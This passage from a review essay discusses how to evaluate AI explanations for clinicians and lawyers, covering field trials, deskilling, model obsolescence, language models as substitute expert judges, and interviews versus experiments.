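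A preregistered study can still be too small or use invalid measures. For example, researchers can commit in advance to measuring overreliance with a badly designed questionnaire. They also need to choose the sample size with a calculation like the one above. Only one of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review both randomly assigned people to different arms and based its sample size on such a calculation, and it was the one with non-expert participants.

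### From written cases to daily work

In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant information and left out most of the rest. The clinician considers one patient and usually has to look at the AI's answer. At work, she may be interrupted, see the answer after she has made up her mind, or never open it. Many of the doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment said they were unlikely to use such a system.

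Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one study, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses, but a study at three other medical centres found a significant improvement. The two studies covered different specialties and used different explanations, so they don't show which features of a workplace make explanations useful.

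People may also use an AI differently over time. None of the 51 studies examined whether clinicians get better at judging when to trust it, or stop reading the explanations after a few weeks. Experience with a system won't necessarily teach people where it fails. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. An independent evaluation later found that it missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, which made the model's overall performance hard to judge.

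People may also lose the skills they need to check the AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, where hospitals had introduced an AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. A different mix of patients could explain the drop, because the study was not randomised. But if skills do decline, a study of people who have just started using an AI will overestimate how well they can check it later.

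The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, shows that a large trial in routine work is possible. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work. The trial tested AI support as a whole, so its results don't show what effect explanations have. A hospital that already uses an AI could test explanations by randomly showing or hiding them for different radiologists or on different days, then comparing missed cancers and reading times.

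### From the models tested to newer ones

Studies with professionals take so long that the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. Goh and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and the trial with AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but their users' mistakes won't necessarily fall in the same proportion. If model errors become rarer, people may look for them less carefully, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

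The main experiments on wrong advice also used artificial errors. Jabbour and colleagues trained models to be biased, Dratsch and colleagues simulated an AI, and Qazi and colleagues deliberately added errors to language-model advice. This let the researchers control how often and in what way the advice was wrong. However, a real model might fail mainly on scans that are also difficult for radiologists, or support a wrong diagnosis with a subtle misreading of the evidence. Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate in the main part of the mammography experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

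Some findings should transfer better than others. Professionals will probably follow some wrong advice from any AI they generally trust, since they have done so with several kinds of system and with human advisers. The size of the effect and the ranking of different explanations could easily change with the model. For example, if one model's heat maps expose its errors and another's don't, findings about the first model's heat maps won't apply to the second's.

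Researchers can make older results more useful by publishing the cases, the AI's output and participants' accuracy on each case. Others could then run a newer model on the same cases. If it makes the same mistakes with similar explanations, the old results are probably still a reasonable guide. Where its mistakes differ, researchers could retest just those cases with a smaller group of professionals.

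### Language models as substitutes for expert judges

Experts are expensive, so some researchers ask language models to judge explanations instead. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested this with an AI that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. Two methods picked out passages meant to explain the AI's predictions. For each of ten cases, one legal expert judged whether these passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there was one. The same expert also judged passages that another expert had chosen from those cases.

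The expert judged that nine of the ten automatic explanations from one method, and seven of the ten from the other, neither supported the conclusion nor were sufficient for it. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Yet the second method had scored best on the study's two main measures of faithfulness. A passage can strongly affect a model's prediction without giving a lawyer any reason to accept it.

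Three language models then judged the same 30 sets of passages. The table shows how well they agreed with the expert when they received no example judgments, as measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

| Model | Kappa for sufficiency (95% confidence interval) | Kappa for support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) |
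| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) |

Adding examples of the expert's judgments raised Gemma's agreement but lowered Llama's. Namazov and colleagues conclude that openly available models are not yet reliable enough for this job, which is fair for the three they tested. But all three are old, and current models might do much better. The intervals are also so wide that Llama's true agreement on sufficiency could be anywhere from negligible to good.

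A more basic problem is that only one expert provided the final judgments. Four legal experts first needed several rounds of discussion over twelve pilot cases to agree on the guidelines. If a second expert following those guidelines would also have agreed with the first at a kappa of only 0.40, Llama would be about as good a substitute as another lawyer. A better test would have several experts judge the same explanations and check whether a language model agrees with them as well as they agree with each other.

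Even a model that passed this test could replace experts only in judging explanations. Its judgments couldn't show whether reading an explanation helps a lawyer make a better decision, because a convincing explanation can lead her to accept a wrong answer. Researchers could still use language models to discard obviously broken explanations, such as random fragments of text, before paying experts to take part in an experiment.

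### Interviews and experiments

Haas and colleagues argue that explanation quality should be assessed with subjective, qualitative and field-specific measures, and that interviews are a flexible way to study it. Their participants saw SHAP scores, counterfactuals and short Anchor rules for one patient, and discussed how detailed and useful each was and how much they trusted it. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

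The interviews revealed problems that accuracy scores would not have shown. Some participants didn't know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it. Others read the counterfactuals as successive steps in a treatment when they were separate alternatives. One wanted normal ranges on the chart, and another said that a risk of 83% meant little without knowing how much it had changed. A developer could fix these problems before running an expensive trial, where they would have made the explanations look ineffective without showing why.

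People can't reliably report whether an explanation would help them catch errors. Eleven participants spoke positively about SHAP when asked whether it helped them recognise when to trust the predictions, but they had seen only one prediction and so couldn't show that they could tell right ones from wrong ones. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's explanations. Haas and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the AI's mistakes. Asking the radiologists which display they preferred would probably not have revealed this.

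The best method depends on the claim. Researchers who want to know what confuses doctors or what information doctors need should ask them. Researchers who claim that an explanation makes diagnosis safer have to measure diagnoses, including some where the AI is wrong. Interviews can then help explain the results. After an experiment like Jabbour and colleagues', for example, researchers could show clinicians the cases where the clinicians had followed the biased model and ask what they thought the highlighted bones meant.
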